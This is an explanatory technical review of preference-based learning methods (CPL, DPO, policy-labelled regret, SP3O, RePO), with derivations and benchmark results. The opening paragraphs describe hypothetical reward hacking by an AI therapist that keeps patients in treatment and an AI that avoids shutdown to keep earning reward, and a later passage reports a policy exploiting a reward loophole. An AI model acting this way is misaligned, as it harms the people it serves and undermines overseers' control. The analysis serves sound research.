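Marklund and colleagues also describe two hypothetical cases. In one, an AI therapist treats people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Exposure therapy might begin by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. A reward function learned from comparisons of therapy transcripts might assign reward to each short success. A cured patient no longer needs the therapist, so the AI could collect more reward by repeating the first exercise forever. The provider could fix this once it noticed, but the AI might then get stuck on another intermediate goal.

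The other case concerns an AI that people want to shut down. If the learned function rewards steps toward shutdown, the AI might stay on so that it can keep taking them. Its reason to avoid shutdown would then be the reward for approaching it, whereas the usual worry is that an AI will avoid shutdown because it needs to keep running to achieve some other goal.

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real systems, since a learned reward function is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. They still expect anticipated reward to influence learned functions heavily, but leave a better definition to future work. Their theorems about severe misalignment apply only to the three-state task, and they haven't tested how often the problem occurs in realistic environments or how to prevent it.

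Marklund and Van Roy propose fitting reward and expectations separately, which addresses the cause directly. But Marklund and colleagues warn that perfect separation may be too difficult, and in the three-state task even a small amount of value left in the reward traps the agent.

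## Contrastive preference learning: fitting a policy directly

Knox and colleagues' method for learning rewards from regret-based comparisons is hard to extend beyond small grids. Contrastive preference learning (CPL) avoids this problem by fitting a policy directly to the raters' choices, without a reward function or reinforcement learning.

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues introduced the method in *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023), published at ICLR in 2024. Two of them had also worked on the 2022 delivery study. Their main step was to replace the optimal advantage in the regret model with the logarithm of a policy's probabilities.

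### A policy that keeps some randomness

The replacement works in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, where an agent gets a bonus for being unpredictable as well as its usual rewards. It tries to maximise the expected value of:

sum over t of γᵗ [ r(sₜ, aₜ) − α log π(aₜ|sₜ) ]

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. The logarithm of a probability is negative, so the second term adds a bonus that is larger for less likely actions. The temperature, α, scales this bonus. When α is near 0, the objective depends almost entirely on rewards.

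Let Q*(s,a) be the value of an action under this objective, including the bonuses the agent will earn later. The best policy then makes each action's probability proportional to exp(Q*/α). Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, give the formulas:

V*(s) = α log [ sum over actions of exp(Q*(s,a)/α) ]

π*(a|s) = exp( (Q*(s,a) − V*(s)) / α )

No other policy does better. If we call these probabilities p, then Q* = V* + α log p. The average payoff of a policy π in the state, counting the bonus, is V* plus α times the average of log p − log π over actions drawn from π. That average is never above zero, and it equals zero only when π equals p.

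Q* − V* is the advantage, so taking logarithms of the second formula gives the identity that CPL uses:

A*(s,a) = α log π*(a|s)

Suppose an agent chooses once between a reward of 1 and a reward of 0, and the task then ends.

| α | Probability of each action | Advantage of each action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 and 0.27 | −0.31 and −1.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 and 0.12 | −0.06 and −1.06 |
| 0.1 | Nearly 1 and nearly 0 | Nearly 0 and nearly −1 |
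| No bonus | 1 and 0 | 0 and −1 |

The two advantages always differ by 1, but the best action's advantage is zero only without the bonus. The "soft" advantage, which includes the bonus, is therefore different from the one in earlier sections.

Soft and ordinary regret can predict different preferences. If a state has exactly two actions and they are equally good, each has a probability of 0.5 and a soft advantage of −0.69α. A rater might compare a one-step segment from that state with one from a state where only one action is possible. Both have zero ordinary regret, so the ordinary regret model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. With α at 1, the soft version gives the segment from the single-action state a 67% chance, or 89% if each segment has three such steps. With α at 0.1, the effect of a single step is small, but it adds up over long segments. The delivery study tested ordinary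 regret, so it provides no direct evidence that people judge by the soft version.

### From the identity to the loss

The regret model scores a segment by its discounted sum of advantages. Replacing each advantage with α log π gives a score that depends only on the policy:

score(σ) = sum over t of γᵗ α log π(aₜ|sₜ)

Let σ⁺ be the segment the rater preferred and σ⁻ the other one. CPL uses the same logistic curve and cross-entropy loss as ordinary reward learning:

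loss = −log logistic( score(σ⁺) − score(σ⁻) )

When α and γ are both 1, the exponential of a segment's score is the product of its action probabilities. Suppose a rater prefers the first of two segments, each with two actions. The policy gives the actions in the first segment probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.4. It gives those in the second 0.5 and 0.2, which multiply to 0.1. The predicted chance that the rater prefers the first segment is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8, so the loss is −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22. If the rater had preferred the second segment, the loss would have been −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.61.

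Training raises the log-probabilities of the actions in the preferred segment and lowers those in the other one. The change is proportional to the probability the model assigned to the wrong answer, here 0.2, so comparisons the policy already predicts well have little effect. Ordinary imitation only raises probabilities, and it would copy the preferred segment's mistakes and learn nothing from the rejected one.

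A lower temperature α makes the policy favor the preferred action more strongly. If raters pick one action over another 80% of the time in one-step comparisons, a policy trained with α = 1 learns to take it four times as often as the other. With α = 0.1, the ratio becomes four to the power of ten, or about a million to one.

The word "contrastive" comes from methods that train a model to score a positive example above negative ones. CPL also works with rankings of several segments, for which the loss uses the probability of choosing the top segment from the whole set, then the next from those that remain, and so on.

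### Probabilities that must sum to 1

In every state, the values of exp(A/α) for a valid soft advantage function must sum to 1 over all the actions. This is hard to enforce when a neural network represents the advantages and the actions are continuous, such as the movements of a robot arm. Fitting a policy directly to the comparisons, instead of fitting an advantage function first and turning it into a policy afterwards, satisfies the condition automatically because a policy's probabilities already sum to 1.

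The same condition rules out the constant that kept the agent in the corridor. With α at 1, adding 1.5 to every advantage would multiply every probability by about 4.5, so the probabilities would no longer sum to 1.

Hejna and colleagues prove that whatever CPL learns is the optimal soft advantage function of some reward function, a property they call consistency. They use the learned α log π as the reward. An agent that follows π then receives a bonus that exactly cancels this reward at every step, so its total is zero. Any other policy gets a lower total, so π is optimal for that reward.

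Consistency holds for any amount of data, but it is a weak guarantee. Even a policy that acts at random is optimal for some reward function, one that gives every action the same reward. Consistency rules out advantages that contradict each other, but it doesn't show that the reward resembles what the raters want.

### What unlimited comparisons guarantee

With unlimited data, the guarantee is much stronger. If raters follow the logistic regret model with soft advantages, and the policy network is flexible enough, Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL recovers the optimal policy for the raters' reward function. A short version of the argument has three steps:

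1. The loss is lowest when the predicted probability for every pair of segments equals the raters' actual probability.
2. Take two segments that are the same except for the last action. Everything else cancels, so their comparison shows the difference between the two actions' advantages.
3. The differences between all the actions in a state, together with the requirement that probabilities sum to 1, determine every probability.

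For example, suppose a state has two actions, α is 1, and the comparisons show that one action's advantage is 1 higher than the other's. The better action must then be about 2.72 times as likely as the other, so their probabilities must be about 0.73 and 0.27.

The published proof instead sums over the last action and removes one step of the segment at a time, which works as written only when γ is 1. The shorter argument also proves the result with discounting. "Optimal" here means optimal for the objective that includes the bonus for randomness, so the policy will still sometimes choose worse actions unless α is very small.

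The theorem also assumes that raters know which actions are best. If CPL were trained on comparisons from the rater who thought the grid wrapped around, it would learn a policy that sends the robot into the wall, because CPL, unlike bootstrapped return, has no separate function for the rater's expectations.

CPL also doesn't produce a reward function that can be used elsewhere. In the delivery study, the computer could use its learned rewards to plan routes on 100 new maps. A CPL policy only specifies which actions to take, so its performance on a new map would depend on how well the network had generalised from the old one.

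Hejna and colleagues acknowledge that CPL requires the rater's discount factor, which would be hard for a person to communicate. They set it to 1 in their CPL experiments.

### Why limited data leave many answers

A real dataset covers only a few of the possible actions. Hejna and colleagues give an example with one state and three actions, in which raters compare only the first two and prefer each equally often. The best fit gives those two actions equal probabilities, but the third can have any probability. A policy with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 has the same loss as one with 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, which usually takes an action no rater has seen.

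The opposite problem arises if raters always prefer the first action. The loss keeps falling as the second action's probability approaches zero, so that action's learned advantage decreases without limit, even if the real difference between the actions is small.

The problem in the three-action example also occurs with longer segments, because the loss depends only on the ratio of the two segments' probabilities. Probabilities of 0.04 and 0.01 give the same loss as the 0.4 and 0.1 in the earlier calculation, although the policy now puts much more weight on actions outside the data. This can be dangerous for a robot, since an unfamiliar action may lead to a state where the policy hasn't learned what to do.

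To discourage this, Hejna and colleagues multiply the rejected segment's score by a number λ between 0 and 1:

loss = −log logistic( score(σ⁺) − λ score(σ⁻) )

With α and γ at 1 and λ at 0.5, this replaces the rejected segment's probability with its square root. The predicted probability is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.316) = 0.56 in the first case and 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.1) = 0.29 in the second.

| Probability of preferred segment | Probability of rejected segment | Plain loss | Loss with λ at 0.5 |
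|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 1.25 |

The loss is now lower for the policy that gives more probability to actions in the data. In the three-action example, the losses are 0.88 for the policy that avoids the unseen action and 1.43 for the one that favours it. The team proves that the change breaks ties this way in general. But the adjusted formula no longer matches the regret model, so the theorem about recovering the optimal policy doesn't cover it.

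This "bias regulariser" comes from *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (An, Zuo and colleagues, 2023). Its method, DPPO, also trains a policy directly from comparisons, but makes no assumption about regret. It measures the average distance between the actions in a segment and the actions the policy would take, and trains the policy to be closer to the preferred segment than to the rejected one. Without the regulariser, the policy could move away from both segments by the same amount without increasing the loss.

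CPL can look very similar in practice. For their main experiments, Hejna and colleagues used a policy that outputs one action with a fixed amount of random variation around it. They computed the log-probability of an action as minus its squared distance from the policy's output, so the score of a segment became:

score(σ) = −α × sum of squared distances between the policy's actions and the segment's actions

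The derivation from regret explains why this score is sensible, but An and colleagues reached nearly the same training rule by assuming only that a good policy should resemble the behaviour people prefer. So even if CPL works well, that alone isn't evidence that people compare trajectories by regret.

Hejna and colleagues also usually trained the policy to imitate all the segments before using any comparisons. This helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

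### Direct preference optimization as a special case

Many developers train language models with a similar method, direct preference optimization (DPO). *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced it to avoid both fitting a separate reward model and running reinforcement learning. Hejna and colleagues show that DPO is a special case of CPL in which the segments are one step long and start in the same state.

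In DPO, the state is a prompt and the whole response counts as one action. Nothing follows the response, so its advantage is its reward minus the value of the prompt:

A*(s,a) = r(s,a) − V*(s)

Both responses answer the same prompt, so V*(s) cancels and the regret model reduces to the partial return model. DPO therefore doesn't favour either account of how people judge.

DPO also penalises the policy for moving away from a reference policy, which is usually the language model before this stage of training. The advantage then depends on how much the probability has changed:

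A*(s,a) = α log [ π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ]

Suppose the reference model gives each of two responses a probability of 1%, and the trained model gives the preferred one 2% and the other 0.5%. The ratios are 2 and 0.5. With α at 1, the predicted preference is 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8, and the loss is again 0.22.

A language model actually writes a response one token at a time, so one could also treat every token as an action. Rafailov and colleagues start from the partial return model for these longer sequences and derive the same DPO loss. They show that the total reward of a response equals the value of the prompt plus the sum of the log ratios for its tokens. The prompt's value cancels as before. This works because two complete responses to the same prompt meet the earlier conditions for partial return and regret to agree. (Adding a given token always produces the same text, so nothing is random.)

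CPL can also compare segments that start in different states or stop before the task ends. Its version with a reference policy extends DPO to such segments, and *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds partly on that version. Hejna and colleagues suggested applying CPL to conversations with several turns, but knew of no dataset of human preferences over such conversations at the time.

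### Tests on a simulated robot arm

Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six simulated robot-arm tasks from MetaWorld. For each task, they trained a mediocre policy, recorded 2,500 attempts with extra random variation in the actions, and cut out segments of 64 steps. They aimed for policies that succeeded about half the time, but the recorded success rates ranged from 16% for pressing a button to 60% for opening a drawer.

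They prepared two kinds of dataset:

- **Dense:** 2,500 segments, with every segment compared with every other, for about 3.1 million comparisons.
- **Sparse:** 20,000 segments, each used once, for 10,000 comparisons.

A simulated rater made these comparisons. The team trained an expert agent until it succeeded every time, then used its value estimates to calculate each segment's regret. They calculated negated regret as partial return plus the change in state value, which is valid in a deterministic environment. Other estimates of negated regret, including α log π from the expert's policy, should in theory have produced identical labels, but in practice the labels differed. So regret was hard to measure accurately even for a simulated rater with a known reward function.

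The main baseline was P-IQL, which fits a reward function by assuming partial return and then trains a policy on the recorded data with an established reinforcement learning algorithm. Because the labels came from regret, P-IQL learned advantages and used them as reward. Hejna and colleagues prove that using exact advantages as reward preserves the optimal policy in the maximum-entropy setting too. They expected the regret labels to help P-IQL because advantages are well-shaped rewards.

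The table gives success rates, in percent, for policies that received measurements of the scene instead of images.

| Task | P-IQL, sparse | CPL, sparse | P-IQL, dense | CPL, dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin picking | 75.0 | 83.2 | 70.6 | 80.0 |
| Button press | 19.5 | 29.8 | 16.2 | 24.5 |
| Door open | 79.0 | 77.9 | 69.0 | 80.0 |
| Drawer open | 76.2 | 79.1 | 71.1 | 83.6 |
| Plate slide | 55.5 | 56.4 | 49.6 | 61.1 |
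| Sweep into | 73.4 | 81.2 | 60.6 | 70.4 |

CPL did better than P-IQL on five of the six tasks with sparse comparisons and on all six with dense ones. With sparse comparisons, the results for opening the drawer and sliding the plate don't show which method is better, because runs of the same method differed by more than the gap between the methods. The team ran each method only four times per task.

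CPL also beat two forms of imitation. One first imitated all the segments, then only the preferred ones. The other imitated the best 5% or 10% of the recorded attempts, chosen with the true reward. This shows that CPL can improve on the best behaviour in its data.

Another method tested against CPL was PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that many developers have used to train language models. PPO trained for an extra 3.84 million steps in the simulator, while CPL used only the recordings. Even so, PPO did better than CPL on only two tasks with sparse comparisons and one with dense comparisons.

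When the policies worked from small images, the gap between CPL and P-IQL narrowed. With dense comparisons, CPL did better on four tasks and about the same on another, but the two methods were roughly equal with sparse comparisons. Hejna and colleagues think that randomly shifting the training images, which they did for both methods, helped P-IQL estimate values.

CPL was much cheaper in every case because it trains only one function. P-IQL also needs a reward function and two value functions.

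| Training from images | CPL | P-IQL |
|---|---|---|
| Time on one graphics processor | 10.2 hours | 16.5 hours |
| Parameters | 2.1 million | 9.6 million |

CPL does have to load whole segments into memory to calculate its loss, so long segments require a lot of graphics memory.

In another experiment, the team kept the number of segments at 5,000 and increased the number of comparisons for each. CPL improved on every task except sliding the plate, while P-IQL improved less and sometimes got worse. The team suspects that P-IQL's reward function no longer fitted the data well. They had tuned both methods with 10,000 comparisons and didn't tune them again, so P-IQL's settings may explain some of the growing gap.

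The scores are also somewhat optimistic. The team tested each policy repeatedly during training, averaged the results over eight neighbouring tests and over the repeated runs, and reported the highest average. This assumes an engineer can test a policy safely and stop training at the right time. Reporting the highest average probably helps methods such as CPL, which can overfit their data quickly, more than it helps P-IQL.

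The labels in these experiments came from regret, so they match CPL's assumption about how raters judge segments. The results show that CPL can learn well from such labels on tasks far more complicated than a grid, but not whether people judge segments this way.

### Results with human labels

Hejna and colleagues used human comparisons collected for *Preference Transformer* (2023). These cover recordings of two simulated robots, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker, that should move forward without falling. The raters, who had co-written that paper, watched pairs of three-second clips. "Expert" recordings mix skilled and mediocre behaviour, while "replay" recordings come from an agent that was still learning.

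Each expert dataset had only 100 comparisons and each replay dataset only 500, so Hejna and colleagues first trained a model to predict which of two segments a rater would prefer, as An and colleagues had done. They then used its predictions to label many more pairs for CPL. The predictor takes entire segments, so it doesn't assign a reward or an advantage to individual steps.

In the table, random behaviour scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The transformer method learns a reward function with a more powerful network and then uses the same reinforcement learning algorithm as P-IQL. The DPPO scores come from An and colleagues, who used the same human comparisons.

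| Recordings | P-IQL | Transformer | CPL | DPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, expert | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 | 108.6 |
| Walker, replay | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 | 50.9 |
| Hopper, expert | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 | 107.2 |
| Hopper, replay | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 | 73.2 |

CPL did much better than the reward-based methods on the hopper's expert recordings and much worse on the walker's replay recordings. Hejna and colleagues suggest that the walker replay comparisons may not follow regret. They had learned from the earlier team that one person made those comparisons using rules planned in advance.

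This explanation isn't very convincing. The instructions published with *Preference Transformer* give the walker no separate rules for replay recordings, and CPL did well on the walker's expert recordings. The rules for the hopper are similar. In both cases, raters had to favour the robot that travelled farther, unless it landed unsteadily or, for the walker, was about to fall or moved abnormally. A rule against a robot that is about to fall depends on what would happen next, so it is closer to regret than to partial return.

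DPPO's scores are another reason for doubt, because DPPO doesn't assume regret yet did almost as badly as CPL on the walker's replay recordings. The two methods scored within three points of each other on all four datasets. Hejna and colleagues built this version of CPL from An and colleagues' DPPO code, keeping the preference predictor and changing mainly the loss and the form of the policy. The problem may therefore come from something the two methods share, such as the predictor or the lack of a value function for combining good parts of different recordings. The reward-based methods scored above 70 with the same human comparisons, so the comparisons contained enough information to do better.

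Comparisons between the two papers need some caution, however. An and colleagues ran the transformer method on the walker's replay recordings and got an average of 43.3, with a standard deviation of 39.8 between runs, whereas Hejna and colleagues got 76.6, with a standard deviation of 3.2.

Even a better score for CPL wouldn't have shown how the raters judged. CPL and P-IQL differ in their training methods as well as their preference models, so a difference in scores could come from either.

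## Later methods for imperfect data and for language models

CPL scores each recorded action as if the best possible behaviour would follow it. But recordings usually come from policies that make mistakes, and raters may not know what the best behaviour is. Several later methods change the score to address these problems, and one of them applies regret to language models.

### Recording which policy acted

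Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, argue that CPL's score isn't really regret, because it ignores who was acting. They replace Q* with Q^π, the expected return from taking the recorded action and then carrying on with π, the policy that made the recording:

CPL: regret(step) = V*(s) − Q*(s,a)

Policy-labelled: regret(step) = V*(s) − Q^π(s,a)

In the earlier corridor, the goal is at cell 3 and each step has a reward of −1. Suppose two robots each step from cell 1 to cell 2. The first always goes straight to the goal. The second turns back half the time when it reaches cell 2. On average it turns back once before finishing, which lowers its expected return by 2.

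| Robot that steps from cell 1 to cell 2 | Regret in CPL | Policy-labelled regret |
|---|---|---|
| Always heads for the goal | 0 | 0 |
| Turns back from cell 2 half the time | 0 | 2 |

The two clips look identical, but the policy-labelled model gives the first robot's clip an 88% chance of being preferred. To choose this way, a rater would have to know which robot was in each clip as well as the best possible return, which is even more than ordinary regret requires.

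Cho and colleagues call the problem with leaving out the policy "likelihood mismatch". In their illustration, recordings from a weak policy make one state look better, and recordings from an optimal policy make another state look better. A learner that assumes the optimal policy made all the recordings can't explain the contradiction by the difference in skill, so it treats the difference as chance in the environment. (This is partly a figure of speech, since CPL never builds a model of the environment. Its score simply leaves out what the policy would do next.)

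To calculate the new score without knowing the rewards, the team proves that, in the maximum-entropy setting CPL uses:

−regret(step) = α [ log π*(a|s) − D ]

D is the expected discounted sum, over all later steps, of the KL divergence between π and π*. KL divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are the same. If π is optimal, D is zero and only CPL's score remains.

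The loss is the same as before, with the policy being trained in place of π*. The first term has the same effect as in CPL. The second moves the trained policy toward the policy that produced the preferred segment and away from the one that produced the other segment. Calculating D exactly would require running the old policies again from every step, so the method estimates D by averaging over the next L steps of the segment. Setting L to 0 gives CPL.

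If the policy was not recorded, the method assumes that it always chose the recorded action. At each step, the formula then counts the log-probability of each of the next L actions again, with a weight of 1/L. Over a whole segment, the first action counts once and any action more than L steps in counts twice. This version is therefore CPL with more weight on later actions, and it contains no information about who acted.

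### What the policy labels add

Cho and colleagues used the same six robot-arm tasks as the CPL study, with two new sets of recordings. One set came from policies that succeeded about half the time, and the other also included policies that succeeded 20% of the time. The table gives the published success rates, in percent, averaged over the six tasks.

| Recordings and comparisons | Imitating preferred segments | P-IQL | CPL | Policy-labelled |
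|---|---|---|---|---|
| One skill level, dense | 58 | 63 | 51 | 68 |
| One skill level, sparse | 55 | 69 | 51 | 72 |
| Two skill levels, dense | 43 | 52 | 34 | 57 |
| Two skill levels, sparse | 44 | 58 | 40 | 66 |

The new method beats CPL by 17 to 26 points. But most of this gap also appears when all the recordings come from policies of one skill level, where there is little difference in skill to mistake for chance. With those recordings, the version without policy information did only slightly worse than the full method. It fell much further behind when the recordings came from two skill levels, which is the best evidence that the policy information itself helps.

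CPL's scores are also suspiciously low. It did worse than imitating the preferred segments, and its success rate at bin picking fell to 23%, from 80% in the original study. Cho and colleagues found that the two methods performed about equally well on the original datasets. The new recordings differ from those datasets in two ways unrelated to the theory. The team kept the steps after the robot had succeeded, which the CPL study had cut, and skipped a training stage that made the preference labels more accurate, so the new method may just cope better with this kind of data.

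The preference labels came from a simulated expert's estimates of regret, as in the CPL study, so they seem to match CPL's assumption about how raters judge. If so, the policy-labelled method performed better even though its model of the rater was less accurate.

On a door-opening task, the new method earned the highest return but often failed to open the door, which the team attributes to a loophole in the task's reward function. In a separate test with new comparisons throughout training, it performed about as well as PEBBLE, an established reward-learning method, with 8.8% as many parameters.

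### Asking the rater only about the policy in the clip

As mentioned earlier, Assmus and colleagues ask raters only to predict how the policy in the clip would carry on, not to know the optimal one. Their method, SP3O, gives a segment with L actions this score:

score(σ) = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(L−2) r_(L−1) + γ^(L−1) Q̂(s_L, a_L)

Q̂ is the rater's estimate of the reward this policy will collect from the last state and action onward. The estimate may be wrong by up to some fixed amount. This resembles bootstrapped return, except that the future value is that of the policy the rater is watching, and the learner never fits it as a separate function.

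SP3O learns without a reward model in four steps:

1. **Record.** The current policy acts, and the computer cuts the recordings into segments and pairs them at random. The segments don't have to start in the same state.
2. **Vote.** Several raters judge each pair. If 40 out of 50 choose the first segment, the estimated probability is 0.8, and reversing the logistic formula gives a gap in score of log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39.
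3. **Adjust.** The computer makes the actions in the higher-scoring segment more likely, in proportion to the gap. It limits how far each action's probability can change before the next recording.
4. **Repeat.** After several adjustments, the new policy makes fresh recordings for raters to compare.

Assmus and colleagues prove that if raters correctly include the value at the end of the segment, the average adjustment points in the same direction as one calculated from full trajectories. The end value is essential because partial return would leave out everything the policy does after the segment ends.

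The value of the starting state matters much less, because no action in the segment can affect it. Subtracting it from the score would not change the average adjustment. SP3O should therefore still work when raters only partly account for the starting state, as the delivery raters did.

A rater's bad prediction matters less in longer segments. With γ at 0.99, an error in Q̂ keeps 96% of its weight in a 5-step segment but only 61% in a 50-step one. But longer segments allow fewer comparisons in the same viewing time, which makes the estimates noisier. In a simulated running task, the best segment length increased with the total viewing time.

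Assmus and colleagues tested SP3O on three simulated robots against methods that compare whole trajectories. With the longest episodes, SP3O beat every rival on each robot with at least one of its three segment lengths. It showed the simulated rater as many steps per update as the two rivals that showed the most, but it needed more answers. With 1,000-step episodes and 20-step segments, the settings imply 2,250 pairs per update with 50 votes on each, or about 11 million answers over a full run. The trajectory methods needed at most 45 pairs per update. The researchers acknowledge that SP3O suits only situations where feedback is easy to get.

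The simulated rater also had an advantage no person would have, because the program calculated Q̂ by looking up what actually happened in the rest of the recording.

In another test, SP3O trained a language model to write less toxic text by comparing individual sentences. It did better than a version of DPO that collects new comparisons during training, and about as well as P3O, the method it extends. With longer texts, SP3O reached low toxicity sooner, while the other two slowed down. But a toxicity classifier scored each sentence on its own, without considering what might follow, so the test didn't use the part of the score that distinguishes SP3O from partial return. The test also didn't include CPL or any other regret-based method.

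### Regret for language models

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, adapt policy-labelled regret to language models. Their method, RePO, treats a response as a series of steps and penalises the model for straying from a reference policy, as DPO does. For the text so far, s, and the next step, a:

−regret(step) = α [ log ( π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) − D ]

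The first part is DPO's score for the step. D again measures how far the model that wrote the response would depart from the optimal policy in later steps. DPO leaves out D. Kim and colleagues interpret this as assuming that the model being trained wrote the responses, but developers often train on responses from other models.

Kim and colleagues argue for regret using the example of unfinished reasoning. If two partial solutions to a maths problem have earned no reward yet, partial return scores them equally, but a person may prefer the one that seems to be heading for the right answer. That preference may change if the person expects the writer to get the ending wrong. People also compare a decision with the available alternatives. The team cites psychological research on both habits but didn't test either on raters.

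They point out that automatic labels are also forward-looking. One common technique is to judge a step by having a model finish the solution many times and counting how often it gets the right answer. That number estimates value, and treating it as the reward for the step is the kind of mistake that trapped the agent on the stepping stone.

This is a good argument against partial return for unfinished work. It is weaker support for regret in particular, because bootstrapped return and SP3O's score also count what a rater expects to happen next. The team's main experiments also compare complete responses to the same prompt, not unfinished work, so a rater has nothing left to predict.

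RePO estimates D from the recorded response by averaging over all the remaining steps. When the writer's probabilities are unknown, a variant called RePO_det assumes that the writer always chose the recorded text. For a 100-step response, its formula counts the log-probability of the first step once, that of the 50th about 1.7 times, and that of the last about 6.2 times. In a maths solution the answer usually comes at the end, so the extra weight there might help for reasons unrelated to regret.

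Full RePO applies the same weights to the trained model's log-probabilities. The writer's probabilities are fixed, so they affect how strongly a pair influences training but not which steps the pair favours.

### What the benchmarks show

For general questions, the team built 16,000 pairs of responses from four models, using scores from GPT-5-mini. For maths, it used more than 60,000 pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution, all written by a single model. The table gives results for two sizes of the Qwen3 model. Arena-Hard is the percentage of responses that an AI judge preferred to a baseline's, and GSM8K and MATH are percentages of maths problems solved. The KTO method learns from "good" or "bad" labels on single responses, using ideas from psychology about how people weigh gains and losses.

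| Test and model size | DPO | KTO | RePO | RePO_det |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard, 1.7 billion parameters | 23.4 | 30.4 | 27.1 | 26.6 |
| Arena-Hard, 4 billion | 44.5 | 63.9 | 60.1 | 59.9 |
| GSM8K, 1.7 billion | 77.3 | 79.7 | 80.5 | 80.7 |
| GSM8K, 4 billion | 87.9 | 90.8 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| MATH, 1.7 billion | 53.4 | 54.4 | 54.5 | 54.8 |
| MATH, 4 billion | 56.7 | 67.4 | 65.5 | 65.7 |

RePO beats DPO on all of these, sometimes by a lot. KTO, which does not use regret, does about as well as RePO, and at the larger size it beats full RePO on all five of the paper's maths tests. Using information about who wrote a response also makes almost no difference, since RePO_det scores nearly the same without it.

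The maths comparison was uneven. The team tuned only RePO and RePO_det, and trained them with a learning rate ten times that of the other methods. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the model, so the other methods may have been undertrained.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether regret reflects a preference for finished work. They cut the last 16 to 80 tokens from correct solutions and added pairs in which the complete version is preferred. These pairs raised the smaller model's GSM8K score from 72.6 to 77.7 with DPO but barely changed it with RePO. They conclude that RePO already has this preference built in. However, in the main results, DPO scores 77.3 on the same test without the extra pairs. The unexplained difference between the two scores without extra pairs is nearly as large as the improvement, so the experiment is weak evidence for their conclusion.

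### Adding safety labels to CPL

*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* keeps CPL's loss and adds a separate label for whether each segment is safe. The policy must score safe segments higher than unsafe ones, and the penalty for failing to do so grows during training until the policy meets a set standard.

Most of the preference labels came from total reward, although the loss assumes regret. The team justifies this by arguing that advantages are shaped rewards and lead to the same best policy, but the two scores can still rank segments differently.

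A small study used human labels for two simulated driving tasks. Policies trained with the method drove safely 85% of the time, compared with 77% for CPL trained on people's overall preferences. This suggests that asking about safety separately is useful, but the study didn't test how people compare segments.

### Whether the gains come from describing people better

The table shows what each method would need in practice. The second column lists what a rater would have to know for the method's assumptions to hold.

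| Method | What the rater must know | What the data must record, besides choices | Labels in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy-labelled | The best possible return, and how the recorded policy would carry on | The policy's action probabilities, or a stand-in | Simulated expert |
| SP3O | How the recorded policy would carry on | The policy's action probabilities, and enough votes to estimate each preference | True rewards; toxicity classifier |
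| RePO | The best possible continuation, and how the writer would carry on | The writer's probabilities, or a stand-in | AI judge; answer checking |
| CPL with safety labels | Which actions are best, and which segments are safe | A safety label for each segment | True rewards and costs; people for two driving tasks |

The gains are evidence that weighting later actions more heavily, collecting fresh comparisons or adding safety labels can produce better policies from the labels these teams used. They can't be credited to a more accurate model of how people compare trajectories, because the first three methods used no human comparisons and the driving study didn't compare preference models.

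Testing these accounts of how people choose would be fairly simple in principle. A team could collect human choices between segments from policies of different skill, tell some raters which policy they were watching, and see which score best predicts the choices. It could then train policies on the same choices, changing only the score.

### Comparisons of conversations and agents' work

The preference models would make clearly different predictions for a language model acting as an agent. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 10 for fixing a bug and loses 1 for each action. The best plan takes two actions to find the cause and one to fix it, so V* at the start is 7.

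| What the agent does in two actions | Partial return | V* at end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the cause | −2 | 9 | 0 |
| Edits an unrelated file, harmlessly | −2 | 7 | 2 |

Partial return gives each clip a 50% chance of being preferred, while regret gives the first clip an 88% chance. SP3O's prediction would also depend on the agent. If the rater expected the first agent to get the fix wrong, its clip's lead would shrink or disappear.

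Human choices between clips like these would be much more informative than further comparisons of complete answers. None of the later methods here used a human dataset of multi-turn conversations, and Hejna and colleagues knew of none in 2023. SWEET-RL labeled its pairs of conversations automatically. The sentences in SP3O's toxicity test are closer to such clips, because they start at different points and can stop before the text ends, but a classifier chose between them.

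To distinguish the partial return and regret models, a dataset would need human choices between stretches of work that start in different situations or stop before the task is done. Some should also involve luck, such as a user who happens to supply the missing detail without being asked, to show whether people are judging the decisions or the results.
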